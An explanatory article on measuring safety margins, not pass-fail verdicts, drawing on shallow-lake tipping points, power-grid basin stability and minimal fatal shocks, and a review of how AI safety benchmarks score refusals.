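# Measuring margins of safety in AI systems instead of pass-fail verdicts

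## What a safety margin measures that a pass-fail verdict does not

A safety margin measures how far a system is from failing. A pass-fail verdict records only whether the system met a requirement or, in a test with many items, the share of items on which it did. Suppose an inspector puts ten tonnes on each of two footbridges and both hold, though one would have given way at eleven tonnes and the other at forty. Both bridges pass. That verdict is correct, and for a crowd of nine tonnes it may be all anyone needs to know, but it doesn't show how much worse conditions can become before each bridge fails. Wet snow on top of a full crowd could bring down the first bridge but would hardly affect the second.

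Most tests of AI systems produce pass-fail verdicts. Two chatbots that each refuse all of a hundred dangerous requests get the same verdict, even if one gives in as soon as someone rewords a request and the other withstands days of effort. Ecologists and engineers have the same problem with forests and power grids, and have developed ways to measure the difference.

### Distance to failure, basin size and recovery time

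The usual picture is a ball at rest at the bottom of a valley. A disturbance is any push from outside the system, such as a storm, a hostile message to a chatbot or further training. After a small push the ball rolls back, but a push that carries it over the ridge leaves it in the next valley, where it stays. The ridge is the failure boundary, the line between acceptable states or inputs and those that count as failure. The basin of attraction is the set of states from which the system returns by itself to a given steady state, here every point from which the ball rolls back to the same resting place. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, put the ball on a track immersed in honey, so it creeps without overshooting and its position alone determines where it ends up.

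The mathematical definition is more general. Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo (2021), in *Resilience of dynamical systems*, define the basin for any attractor, whether the system settles at a single point, into a repeating cycle or into something more complicated. A starting state belongs to the basin if the path from it converges to the attractor as time goes to infinity.

Three margins follow from the picture. Distance to failure is the size, in a stated unit, of the smallest disturbance that takes the system across the failure boundary. For the ball, it is the distance to the nearest point of the ridge. Basin size, also called basin stability, is the share of a stated set of disturbances from which the system returns. Recovery time is how long a disturbed system takes to return to acceptable behaviour.

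Lundström (2017), in *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures*, turns these ideas into a recipe for a computer. The analyst chooses a set of disturbances, preferably ones that the system may meet in reality, and simulates each of them. For every run the program records whether the system came back and, if it did, after how long. Then

basin size ≈ (number of disturbances with a return) / (number tried)

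distance to failure ≈ the smallest disturbance, among those tried, with no return

and the recorded times give the recovery time, as an average or as a worst case. One batch of simulations is enough for all three. "Coming back" means entering a small zone around the resting state, and the analyst has to fix the size of that zone beforehand. The estimate of distance also errs in a known direction. A random sample can miss the most dangerous push, so the true distance may be shorter than the estimate and is never longer. Lundström suggests sampling more heavily near the edge of the basin, if anyone knows where the edge is.

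With a deadline, recovery time affects basin size and distance. Lundström also counts a run as a failure if the system recovers too late, which shrinks the basin and can shorten the distance. For example, a hospital generator that takes up to a week to recover from faults, but always does, would have a perfect basin size if late recoveries didn't count as failures. With the deadline, its basin size is poor.

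The three measures can disagree. A ball in a steep, narrow valley returns fast, but a modest push takes it over the edge, while a ball in a wide, shallow valley returns slowly from almost anywhere. Lundström draws a less obvious case, with three balls on three stands shaped identically near the resting point. After a tiny nudge all three balls return equally fast, so the stands are tied on recovery. The first stand has the largest basin and the second the smallest, so the second is the worst by basin size. The third has a medium-sized basin, but its ball rests close to one edge and is the easiest to knock off, so the third is the worst by distance to failure.

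The two measures disagree because basin size takes into account all the disturbances in the set, while distance to failure depends only on the weakest spot. Which matters more depends on the source of the disturbances. Wind pushes in more or less random directions, but a saboteur looks for the weakest spot, so a large basin offers little reassurance against sabotage.

A model of the Amazon rainforest in Menck and colleagues shows how far recovery time can mislead when it is the only measure. Let C be the share of an area that forest covers. Trees bring rain, so the forest grows only while its cover exceeds a critical threshold C_crit:

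dC/dt = r(1 − C)C − xC if C is above C_crit

dC/dt = −xC otherwise

Here r is the growth rate and x is the death rate. The forest settles at C = 1 − x/r and recovers from small losses of cover at the rate r − x. A drier climate raises C_crit but does not change r or x. With r = 1 and x = 0.2 per year, for example, the forest covers 0.8 of the area and recovers from small losses at a rate of 0.8 per year. If C_crit is 0.3, loggers would have to clear half of the whole area to tip the forest into savanna, and the forest returns from 70% of all possible levels of cover. If drought raises C_crit to 0.7, the forest still recovers from small losses at the same rate, but clearing a tenth of the whole area is enough to tip it into savanna, and it returns from only 30% of levels.

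Slowing recovery, which ecologists have used in lakes as an early warning of collapse, would therefore give no warning in this forest. The model is deliberately crude, and its abrupt threshold produces this effect. Recovery does slow down when a valley flattens gradually before it vanishes, but nobody can tell from the recovery rate alone which sort of valley the system is in. Lundström mentions the crash of a YF-22 fighter aircraft in April 1992, which researchers attribute to a sudden switch into a different and unsafe pattern of motion. Analyses that consider only very small disturbances cannot detect such a switch.

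### Persistence under shocks and speed of return

In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, the ecologist C. S. Holling (1973) distinguished stability from resilience. He defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster it returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. He defined resilience as persistence, a system's ability to absorb shocks and keep the same relationships among its parts.

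Holling's main example was the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks the fir forests of eastern Canada. Six outbreaks had occurred since the early 1700s, and between them the insect was very rare. An outbreak needs mature fir and a run of unusually dry years. It kills most of the mature fir but spares much of the spruce and all of the birch, which the fir would otherwise crowd out. Young fir then grows back, and the cycle repeats. The forest is not steady, but it has persisted, and Holling argued that it persists because of these swings. Thirty years of survey data on Canadian forest insects showed a similar pattern. Insect populations in regions with a harsh climate fluctuated widely and withstood extreme years, while those in mild regions were steadier but coped less well with chance extremes.

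The Great Lakes fisheries were the opposite case. Catches of lake sturgeon, herring and whitefish stayed high through a long period of intensive fishing, then fell suddenly. The fish did not return to their earlier numbers when fishing eased. Anyone who judged the stock by the annual catch would have recorded a pass every year until catches fell.

Holling also proposed measures, including the area of the basin, a precursor of basin size, and the height of the lowest point on the basin's rim, which indicates how much the forces on the system must change before every path leads to extinction. He conceded that both require immense knowledge of the system. Simulation has since made the first practical where a good model exists, as it does for power grids.

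Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, later introduced the names that most ecologists now use. He called speed of return and resistance near equilibrium "engineering resilience", and the size of shock that a system can absorb before it changes character "ecological resilience". He also described cases in which managers improved engineering resilience at the expense of ecological resilience. On the grasslands of east and south Africa, wild herds grazed hard and then moved on, which kept drought-resistant grasses in the mix. Ranchers replaced the herds with a steady, moderate number of cattle. More productive grasses took over and output rose for a time, but a drought that the old grassland would have survived could now turn the land to shrub. Holling concluded that reducing variability inevitably lowers resilience. A collection of case histories can't support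 a claim that strong, but the cases do show that a manager can raise one margin while lowering another without noticing.

Calling a system "resilient" conveys very little unless the writer names the measure, because the word has many definitions. Krakovská and colleagues list 22 mathematical indicators of resilience, ten of the engineering type and twelve of the ecological type. Proverbio, Katz and Giordano (2025) report up to 70 definitions in *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology*. Most concern some combination of the size of shock a system withstands, how fast it recovers, and its capacity to adapt over long periods. "Stability" is also ambiguous. Biologists often use it to mean the rate of return to equilibrium, while control engineers may mean only that a system which starts near its equilibrium stays near it.

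### What AI safety benchmarks report

Much AI safety testing concerns language models. A language model is a program that takes in a text and computes how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Its predictions depend on its weights, often billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a very large body of text. The prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model to respond to. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the prompt asks. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. Developers use it, among other things, to teach a model to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones. Prompts and fine-tuning can both act as disturbances, but only fine-tuning changes the weights.

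A benchmark is a standard set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Many safety benchmarks send a model harmful requests and report either the number it refuses or the attack success rate, which is the share it complies with under a given attack. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks to see what they measure. They searched conference proceedings and preprints for papers whose title or abstract combined "benchmark" with words such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "red teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), then sorted the results by hand. Two of them coded ten items as a trial, and the team revised the rules after the two compared their disagreements. All five authors then divided up the papers, and a second author checked each assignment.

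Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79%) rely mainly or only on binary proportions: biased or unbiased, harmful or harmless, attack succeeded or failed. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for their grades, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 use their authors' own judgement or labels from a language model, or give no reason. Yu and colleagues stopped collecting papers when new ones no longer showed new patterns. This is a sensible way to find out what practices exist but a weaker basis for percentages, and they call their counts indicative. Binary scoring would still be the normal practice even if the counts were far off.

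These figures do not show how many benchmarks measure a margin. A severity grade describes how bad a failure was, not how close the system had been to failing. A refusal rate comes closer to measuring a margin because it is calculated like basin size, as items survived divided by items tried, but it usually lacks a stated range of disturbances that the items represent. About 89% of the benchmarks use fixed, predefined data, so a tester who follows them does not increase the pressure on a model until it fails. Such a test can measure the distance to failure only if its items vary in strength.

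The mix of test items also matters, as Yu and colleagues show by multiplying failure rates by how often each kind of request occurs in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 80.6% of a benchmark's requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those concerning violence and extremism. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, sexual content makes up 5.93% of queries and violence and extremism 0.79%. By this estimate, failures on sexual content amount to about 1.15% of all queries and failures on violence and extremism to about 0.12%, a nearly tenfold difference, although the refusal rates are only about four points apart. The paper's main text attributes the larger figure to violence, but the refusal rates in its appendix show that it belongs to sexual content. WildChat is not a representative sample of users, and the estimate is rough, but the gap is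 too large to depend on small errors in the figures.

Yu and colleagues recommend "safety margins", but they use the term for an allowance for the unknown rather than a measured distance to failure. Engineers make a similar allowance when they multiply an expected load by a safety factor. The review proposes treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in actual use, and adding an allowance for untested risks and changed conditions. The size of that allowance would come from experts or conservative assumptions. To measure a distance to failure, a tester has to push the system until it fails and needs a unit for the push. The unit can be tonnes for a bridge, but it is much harder to choose one for a language model.

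## Lakes: slowing recovery as a warning of collapse

A shallow lake can be clear or murky under the same conditions. Ecologists call these alternative stable states. Each persists, and the lake returns to it after a small disturbance. In the ball analogy, they are neighbouring valleys with a ridge between them. Ecologists have tested on whole lakes whether slowing recovery shows that a system is nearing the ridge.

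### Two states under the same conditions

Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands is about 1.5 metres deep on average. In the early 1960s its water was clear and meadows of stonewort, an underwater plant, covered much of its bed. Sewage works and farmland streams then loaded it with phosphorus, which feeds algae. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues (2007) report in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* that the plants vanished at phosphorus levels above 0.20 milligrams per litre but came back only below 0.10. At 0.15 milligrams per litre, the lake could be in either state, depending on its history. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

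Each state maintains itself. Plants keep the water clear by holding down sediment, competing with algae for nutrients and sheltering the tiny animals that eat algae. In murky water, plants get too little light, and bream keep stirring up mud as they feed on the bottom. In 1979 the inflow of phosphorus fell from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1. The algae soon declined, but the water stayed murky because suspended sediment blocked most of the light. The whole lake was not clear again until 1996, after fishing crews had reduced the bream from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare.

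The fishing changed a second condition, so the lower figure is not a threshold for phosphorus alone. Ibelings and colleagues also had to reconstruct the plant cover of the 1960s from counts of water birds, and they accept that field data cannot prove cause and effect.

In a model, phosphorus can be the only thing that changes. Batt, Eason and Garmestani (2019), in *Time scale of resilience loss*, use one for deep lakes, where X is the phosphorus in the water, M the phosphorus in the sediment and I the yearly input, all per square metre:

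dX/dt = I − (s + h)X + rMR

dM/dt = sX − bM − rMR

R = X^q / (m^q + X^q)

Phosphorus settles at the rate s, flows out at the rate h and is permanently buried at the rate b. The term rMR is the phosphorus that the sediment releases back into the water. With q = 8, R works almost like a switch. The sediment keeps its phosphorus while X is well below m and releases it at nearly the full rate once X is well above m.

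With the values that Batt and colleagues chose, the model lake has only a clear state when the input is below about 0.52 grams a year and only a murky state when it is above about 1.00. In between, either state is possible. At an input of 0.75, for example, the water can hold a steady 0.9 grams of phosphorus per square metre or a steady 4.0. A manager who lets the input rise past 1.00 has to cut it by almost half to get the clear lake back. Managers would therefore benefit greatly from knowing beforehand that the limit is near, but they can't measure it directly in a real lake.

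### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

Let x be the state of the lake, such as its amount of algae, and let dx/dt = f(x). At equilibrium, x = x* and f(x*) = 0. For a small deviation y = x − x*, only the slope of f at the equilibrium matters:

dy/dt ≈ λy, where λ = f′(x*)

y(t) = y(0) exp(λt)

If λ is negative, the deviation shrinks to 1/e, or about 37%, of its original size after a time of 1/|λ|. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) calls 1/|λ| the characteristic return time. In a system with many variables, λ is the rate of the slowest-fading deviation. The lake returns on its own, but a language model that has learned to misbehave returns to good behaviour only if someone retrains it.

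Close to a tipping point like those in the lake model, a system behaves, in suitable units, like

dx/dt = a − x²

where a is how far conditions still are from the tipping point. The resting state is at x = √a and the ridge is at x = −√a, so the distance to failure is 2√a. The slope at the resting state is λ = −2√a. The recovery rate and the distance to failure are therefore the same number here, and both reach zero when a does. This is critical slowing down. It is the reason why recovery time, which an observer can measure safely, may reveal something about distance to failure, which an observer could otherwise find only by tipping the lake. In the Amazon model the ridge moved while the slope at the resting state stayed the same, so this link was missing.

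Nobody has to push the lake to measure λ, because wind, rain and passing clouds push it all the time. Each reading keeps a share exp(λΔt) of the previous deviation, where Δt is the time between readings, and the new pushes make up the rest. If these pushes are random, the correlation between successive readings is exp(λΔt). Take daily readings:

| Rate λ, per day | Return time | Correlation between successive days | Variance, relative to the first row |
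|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 days | 0.61 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 10 days | 0.90 | 5 |

When a lake recovers more slowly from disturbances, their effects accumulate and the variance rises. Rising variance and rising correlation between successive measurements are the usual early-warning signals, but both are reliable only if the disturbances themselves don't change. Stormier weather raises the variance, and longer spells of weather raise the correlation, even if the lake is no closer to collapse.

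The correlation also depends on the time between readings. At five-minute intervals, the two lakes in the table would have correlations of 0.998 and 0.9997, so no fixed value can serve as a warning threshold. The correlation is useful only when tracked over time or compared with that of another lake measured in the same way. Batt and colleagues found that the trend persisted when they changed the interval, both in their model and in measurements from a real lake that researchers were fertilising.

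### The Peter Lake experiments

Peter Lake and Paul Lake, in Michigan, were two basins of one hourglass-shaped lake until researchers divided them with an earthen dike. In 2008 small fish dominated Peter Lake and largemouth bass dominated Paul Lake. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tried to shift Peter Lake slowly to the bass-dominated state by adding bass. Bass eat small fish, and small fish eat zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae, so a change at the top of the food web eventually affects the algae. The researchers left Paul Lake alone as a reference so that they could distinguish the effects of the added bass from those of bad weather, which would affect both lakes.

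Peter Lake had 39 adult bass at the start. The team added 12 in July 2008 and 30 more in June and July 2009, and the bass produced about 1,300 young that year. The small fish dwindled, and by mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of zooplankton and algae.

The team measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every day in summer. From the latest 28 readings they computed the variance, the correlation and a return rate. The return rate is one minus the slope of the line that best predicts each day's reading from the previous day's. It would be 0.39 and 0.10 for the two cases in the table, and it is zero at a tipping point. Peter Lake's return rate was close to zero from 4 to 29 July 2009 and again in 2010 until 25 July. The variance in Peter Lake was at times much higher than in Paul Lake.

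The first of these episodes came about thirteen months before the two food webs converged, which marked the end of the transition. Carpenter and colleagues saw the signals while the change was under way. Because they do not know its exact mechanism, nobody can say when the lake crossed a threshold or whether the signals came first.

A 28-day window is also short. If the true correlation is 0.61, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.15, so a single window can barely distinguish it from 0.90. Carpenter and colleagues tried windows of 14 to 42 days and found similar patterns with all those longer than 21 days. They also tested whether simple linear processes, which can produce false signals, would explain the chlorophyll readings, and rejected that explanation for Peter Lake (p = 0.011) but not for Paul Lake (p = 0.184). This is decent evidence from one pair of lakes under conditions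 the team calls ideal, with slow change, frequent sampling and a neighboring reference lake. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter concedes that such intense monitoring may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

The experiment did not show whether a manager who sees the signals can still act in time. In 2015 researchers fertilised Peter Lake to cause an algal bloom, having set in advance the limits at which they would stop. Batt and colleagues report that the team added 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre a day, along with nitrogen, from 1 June until 29 June, when the signals appeared. According to the University of Virginia, the algae soon declined to conditions like those in the unfertilised lake. In *Lake Experiments to Test Early Warnings of Resilience Loss* (2017), Pace, who led the work,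 describes this as a reversal of the transition. A third lake, which the team kept fertilising, developed a large bloom.

Algae that lose their supply of nutrients would probably decline with or without a warning, and a different lake cannot show for certain how Peter Lake would have responded to more fertiliser. But the team computed the alarm as the readings came in and acted on it in time, whereas most other evidence for early-warning signals comes from looking back at a collapse.

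Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) report a larger set of trials in *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes*. They fertilised whole lakes six times, for one season each, and five of the fertilisations led to blooms. In all but one instance, at least one indicator gave an alarm between 1 and 61 days before the peak, and larger blooms set off more alarms. With 61 days' warning, a manager could change what flows into a lake, but one day is only enough to close a beach. Counting an alarm from any one indicator is a generous standard, because the team tracked several and each extra indicator adds another chance of a false alarm.

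### Missed collapses and false alarms

A single storm or spill can push a lake over the ridge with no earlier change in λ, so there is no slowing to detect. Carpenter and colleagues write that monitoring can also miss a collapse if conditions change too fast, measurement errors are large, or several nonlinear processes interact and dampen the signal.

The opposite error, a false alarm, is harder to notice because of how researchers have chosen their cases. Many studies took a famous collapse, examined the records from just before it and found rising variance or correlation. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point but crossed into another state by chance. When they analysed only the runs with a crossing, the usual indicators gave more false positives. The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse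 the chance of the evidence given guilt with the chance of guilt given the evidence. The equivalent mistake here is to confuse how often collapsed systems show the signal with how often systems that show the signal are heading for collapse.

The same pair explained the mechanism a year later in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013). To cross a ridge by chance, a system needs a run of pushes in the same direction. On the way up, successive readings resemble each other and stray far from the average, so correlation and variance both rise. Studying only systems that crossed therefore also selects for these runs. The Peter Lake experiments largely avoid this problem because the researchers chose the lake before anything had happened to it and monitored an untouched lake at the same time.

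Long records from lakes where nobody experimented have been less encouraging. Gsell (2016) and an international team tested four common indicators on 16 to 34 years of monitoring data from five lakes, including Lake Veluwe. NIOO-KNAW's *Testing early warning signals for crises, in lakes* reports that they found warnings only in some cases. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023) examines both older and newer indicators using plankton records from lakes around the world. Few of the abrupt changes in these records were critical transitions. If that is typical, the indicators often fail because there was no tipping point to detect, and better statistics would not fix that.

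### What a signal is worth

The dispute has since moved to the climate, where nobody can run a reference planet. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, argue that a part of the climate system can recover more slowly without having a tipping point at all. They want separate tests of whether a tipping point exists. In a release from the Alfred Wegener Institute, Skiba recommends combining the signal with the probability that researchers assigned to the tipping point before they saw it:

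odds after the signal = odds before × (chance of the signal if a tipping point is near) / (chance of the signal if not)

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of lakes in a region are close to a tipping point, and that rising correlation appears in 80% of those lakes and 10% of the others. A lake with rising correlation then has a 14% chance of being close to a tipping point. If other evidence had already put that chance at 50%, the same signal would raise it to 89%. Two experts can therefore reasonably disagree about what the signal means if they start with different estimates of the risk.

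Defenders of the signals have a good answer to the objection about chance. The Global Tipping Points (2023) report points out that random shocks also tip a system more easily when it is losing resilience, so a signal of lost resilience can be useful even if it cannot predict the shock. This answer works only where resilience has declined, and it had not declined in Boettiger and Hastings's simulations.

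Evidence from outside lakes also supports the defenders. An October 2025 review in *Nature Geoscience*, which the Planetary Security Initiative (2025) summarises, concludes from observations that the Greenland ice sheet, the Atlantic overturning circulation, the South American monsoon and the Amazon rainforest have all lost stability in recent decades. Rietkerk and colleagues' objection applies here too, since a loss of stability does not by itself establish that a threshold is near. Christiansen and Yang (2026), in *On the robustness of Early Warning Indicators*, are testing the indicators in climate models with known tipping points, and still describe the indicators' reliability for the climate as an open question.

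Boettiger and Hastings still favour using the signals, but within a decision-theoretic approach. How strong a signal has to be before anyone acts would depend on the harm a false alarm would do and the harm a missed collapse would do. Pausing the fertiliser in Peter Lake on a false alarm would have wasted a few weeks of an experiment. Farmers and towns upstream of a lake would lose far more from a false alarm, but a missed collapse can also do lasting harm, as Lake Veluwe took 17 years to clear after the cut in phosphorus.

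## Power grids: how large a disturbance the system survives

Power grids are easier to study than real lakes, where finding the exact distance to failure would mean tipping the lake. Engineers know a grid's equations well enough to simulate it and push the simulation until it fails. They can do this thousands of times with different disturbances, which makes it practical to estimate both basin size and distance to failure.

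### Why generators must keep in step

All the generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, at 50 or 60 cycles a second. If one falls out of step, power surges back and forth between it and the rest of the grid, and automatic switches disconnect equipment before the surges damage it. Each disconnection disturbs the grid again and can throw other generators out of step, and the cascade can end in a blackout.

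The standard model is the swing equation, which treats a generator as a heavy spinning mass. For one generator on a single line to a very large grid, it is

dθ/dt = ω

dω/dt = P − αω − K sin θ

Here θ is the angle by which the generator leads the grid, and ω is the rate at which that angle changes, so the two run at the same frequency when ω = 0. P is the power driving the generator minus the power used locally, α is the damping, and K is the maximum power the line can carry. P, α and K are scaled by the generator's inertia. The term K sin θ is the power flowing out through the line. In the steady state it equals P, which is possible only if K is at least P.

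When a short circuit makes the switches cut the line for a moment, the generator cannot send out its power, so it speeds up and θ grows. When the line reconnects, the outflow slows the generator down again, but only if θ has not grown too far, because sin θ falls once the angle passes 90 degrees. With P = 16, K = 128 and α = 0.4 (time in seconds), which are realistic values for a large power station, the generator gets back in step with the grid after an interruption of 0.5 seconds but not after one of 0.6 seconds. After the longer interruption, it settles at about 6 cycles a second above the grid's 50. For this one kind of fault, the distance to failure is therefore between 0.5 and 0.6 seconds.

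### Estimating basin stability

Real grids also suffer sudden changes in demand, drops in wind power and several faults in a row, and these can push a generator to almost any combination of θ and ω. Menck and colleagues therefore defined basin stability as the probability that the system returns after a random disturbance:

S = ∫ 1_B(x) ρ(x) dx

The function 1_B(x) equals 1 if the state x is in the basin of attraction and 0 otherwise. The density ρ(x) describes how likely a disturbance is to push the system to x. S therefore depends on both the grid and the chosen disturbances. AI researchers have since applied the idea of a basin to the weights of language models.

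The integral is infeasible to solve directly for a large grid but easy to estimate by sampling, much as in Lundström's method. In *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016) draw N disturbed states at random from ρ, simulate each one and use the share that return as the estimate of S. The runs are independent and each returns with probability S, so the standard error is √(S(1 − S)/N). If 450 of 500 runs return, the estimate is 0.90 and its standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or about 0.013. The true value is probably between 0.87 and 0.93.

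The error formula does not include the number of variables, so a larger grid makes each run slower but does not require more runs for the same precision. Similarly, a poll of a thousand people is about as precise for a large country as for a small one. A grid with 236 nodes, the points where lines meet, has 472 variables in this model. Trying just two values of each variable in every combination would take about 10^142 runs, but 500 random runs give an error of 0.013.

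Sampling takes many more runs when failures are rare. If one disturbance in 10,000 causes a collapse, estimating that share to within a tenth of its value takes about a million runs. The method also needs a model to simulate. *Estimating nonlinear stability from time series data* (van Kan, Jegminat and Donges, 2021) discusses how to estimate basin stability from observations instead, but the record must include strong disturbances and be long compared with the time the system takes to recover.

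### Dead ends in the Northern European grid

The cheapest way to connect a new power station is to run a single line to the nearest point of the grid. The group that introduced basin stability calls this kind of connection a dead end, and simulated how dead ends affect the rest of the grid. For each node, it ran 500 simulations in which that node started at a random angle and frequency while every other node started in step. The node's basin stability was the share of those runs in which the whole grid returned to step.

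The researchers began with 1,000 artificial grids of 100 nodes each, then used the layout of the Northern European grid, with 236 nodes and 320 lines. They randomly made half the nodes generators and half consumers, and gave all lines the same capacity, so that only the layout could explain differences between nodes.

Nodes next to a dead end tended to have poor basin stability, even when they had many lines. On average, their stability was much worse than that of the node at the tip of the dead end. In most of the grid, a strong disturbance desynchronised only the node that received it. A disturbance near a dead end could also travel into it and desynchronise the nodes there, so there were more ways to fail.

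The group then added 27 lines to the simulated grid, 8% of the total, to turn dead ends into loops. This eliminated all cases of nodes with a basin stability below 0.30. Thirty nodes improved significantly, but two fell from above 0.95 to a middle value, and the researchers could not explain why. Some of the new lines might also be impossible to build, for example across mountains.

The researchers also measured how fast the grid recovered from a small push at each node. The rate was the same for every node, partly because they had given every generator the same damping. Ranking the nodes by recovery time would therefore not have identified any of the dead ends.

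Menck and colleagues had found a sharper conflict in networks of chaotic oscillators. They started with a ring in which each oscillator was linked only to its neighbours, then rewired more and more of the links at random. By the usual test for small disturbances, the networks became easier to synchronise, but their basin stability fell exponentially. Real power grids are between regular and random, and Menck and colleagues conjecture that this is a compromise between ease of synchronisation and basin stability. Chaotic oscillators are a poor model of generators, so the conjecture needs better evidence.

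The advice to avoid dead ends may not hold for every future grid. In *Ambient Forcing*, Büttner, Kurths and Hellmann (2022) simulated 100 artificial grids in which both producers and consumers connect through inverters, the electronics that link solar panels and batteries to the grid. In these grids, the number of lines at a node predicted its basin stability better than its position relative to dead ends did.

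### The smallest shock that causes a collapse

A large basin can have an edge very close to the resting state. Suppose a ball rests in the middle of a flat disc with a radius of 10 metres. A thin, wedge-shaped crack starts one metre from the ball and widens towards the rim. If the crack takes up 1% of the disc, about 99% of random pushes leave the ball on the disc, but a one-metre push in the wrong direction can lose it. Random pushes also tend to overestimate the distance to the crack. Of 500 pushes, about five land the ball in the crack, mostly near the rim where it is wide, and the shortest of them is typically almost four metres long. In a grid with hundreds of variables, random pushes are even less likely to find a narrow weak spot.

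Halekotte and Feudel (2020), in *Minimal fatal shocks in multistable complex networks*, therefore search for the weak spot deliberately. Their program first tries random shocks, and after each collapse it tries only smaller ones. It then keeps the size of the smallest fatal shock fixed and changes its direction to make the disturbance grow as much as possible. It reduces the size slightly and adjusts the direction again, repeating this until it can no longer cause a collapse. The smallest shock that still caused one is the minimal fatal shock. Its size is the distance to failure, and its direction shows where the grid is weak.

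They applied the search to a model of the Great Britain grid with 120 nodes and 165 lines. The grid was most vulnerable at its seven northernmost nodes, which depend on a single line to the rest of the grid. Roles were assigned at random, which made five of these nodes consumers and only two generators, so the line was already close to its limit. The smallest fatal shock slowed the northern nodes and sped up others further away. The frequencies soon evened out, but by then the angles had drifted so far apart that the line would have had to carry more than its capacity, and part of the north fell out of step.

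Disturbing one node at a time cannot reveal this weakness, because the shock that triggers it is a coordinated disturbance at many nodes. A storm is unlikely to produce such a shock, but an attacker who controlled enough equipment might.

Halekotte and Feudel cannot rule out a smaller fatal shock, so their figure is an upper limit on the distance to failure. They repeat the search from many starting points and keep the smallest result. The other results point to further weak lines.

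The distance also depends on how the analyst measures the size of a shock. Halekotte and Feudel disturbed only the frequencies, because angles and frequencies have different units and can't be combined into a meaningful length. They calculated the size of a shock as the square root of the sum of the squared pushes, so ten pushes of 1 are about as large as a single push of 3.2. Measuring a shock by its largest single push might reveal a different weak spot. Halekotte and Feudel acknowledge that this choice is a matter of interpretation as well as technique.

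### How the choice of disturbances and model changes the result

*Multi-node basin stability in complex dynamical networks* (Mitra, Choudhary and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a system that rests at 2 and returns there from any state between 1 and 3. If the disturbed states are spread evenly from 0 to 4, its basin stability is 0.5. If they are spread evenly from −2 to 6, its basin stability is 0.25, although the system is the same and the distance to failure is still 1. A basin stability value therefore cannot be interpreted unless the analyst states the range of disturbances.

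Grid studies can include disturbances far larger than any an operator would see. In *The impact of model detail on power grid resilience measures*, Auer, Kleis and colleagues (2018) drew frequency disturbances of up to 87 cycles a second for the Scandinavian grid, whereas real control systems act at a deviation of about 0.2. The resulting values are useful for comparing nodes but are not the probability of a blackout. The comparisons may depend less on the range, since the pattern did not change when Menck and colleagues repeated their work on oscillator networks with other ranges.

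Basin stability also counts a run as a success no matter how far the frequency swings before it recovers. On a real grid, large swings would trigger switches that disconnect equipment long before the frequency recovered. Auer and colleagues therefore also measured survivability, the share of disturbances after which the system never leaves a permitted range.

Many threats to a grid, such as the spread of rooftop solar panels that overload local lines, are not sudden pushes. *Resilience basins of complex systems* (Bien, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to any influence that an analyst can describe with numbers. In the paper's simple model, household batteries achieved at most 70% of the resilience that the best line upgrades did. This result is not meant as advice for real grids, but it shows that the method can compare two remedies on one scale.

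The basin's boundary poses another difficulty, because it can be so intricate that rounding errors determine where a run ends. Schultz and colleagues tested this on a driven pendulum with a fractal boundary, one that stays intricate at any magnification. When they changed the precision of the arithmetic, some individual runs ended in a different state, but the share that returned hardly changed because errors in one direction roughly cancelled those in the other. This is reassuring for grids, since Halekotte and Feudel found fractal structures in the Great Britain model.

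The method failed for riddled basins, in which every point that leads back has other points arbitrarily close to it that lead elsewhere. In such a system the distance to failure is zero, even though nearly all small disturbances may be harmless. The estimates for these basins changed by up to 50% depending on the numerical precision. Schultz and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate at lower precision. If the result changes by less than the standard error, rounding is not a serious problem.

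A wrong model is harder to detect, because more runs only make the wrong answer more precise. The swing equation assumes constant voltage, which is fairly accurate for the first second or so after a disturbance. Auer and colleagues added changing voltages and disturbed each node of the Scandinavian grid 200 times in both models. Basin stability stayed similar at most nodes but fell sharply at a few. In one artificial grid, it changed at almost every node. Some operating states that were stable in the swing equation became unstable once voltage could vary. Survivability changed little, because the largest frequency swing usually comes before the voltage has time to respond.

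### The N-1 rule

Grid operators mostly rely on a different test, the N-1 rule, which requires a grid with N components to keep running if any one of them fails. Engineers check this by simulating each fault in detail, which gives a pass-fail verdict on a list of single faults. The test's great advantage is realism, since the list contains faults that actually happen and the simulations use much better models than the swing equation.

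A grid passes the N-1 rule whether a fault leaves the remaining lines at 60% of capacity or at 99%. A pass can also hide the weakness that dead ends cause. Builders usually connect a power station at a dead end with two parallel circuits, so that one can fail without cutting off the station, as the rule requires. But the layout is still a dead end, and in the simulations it weakened the nodes around it.

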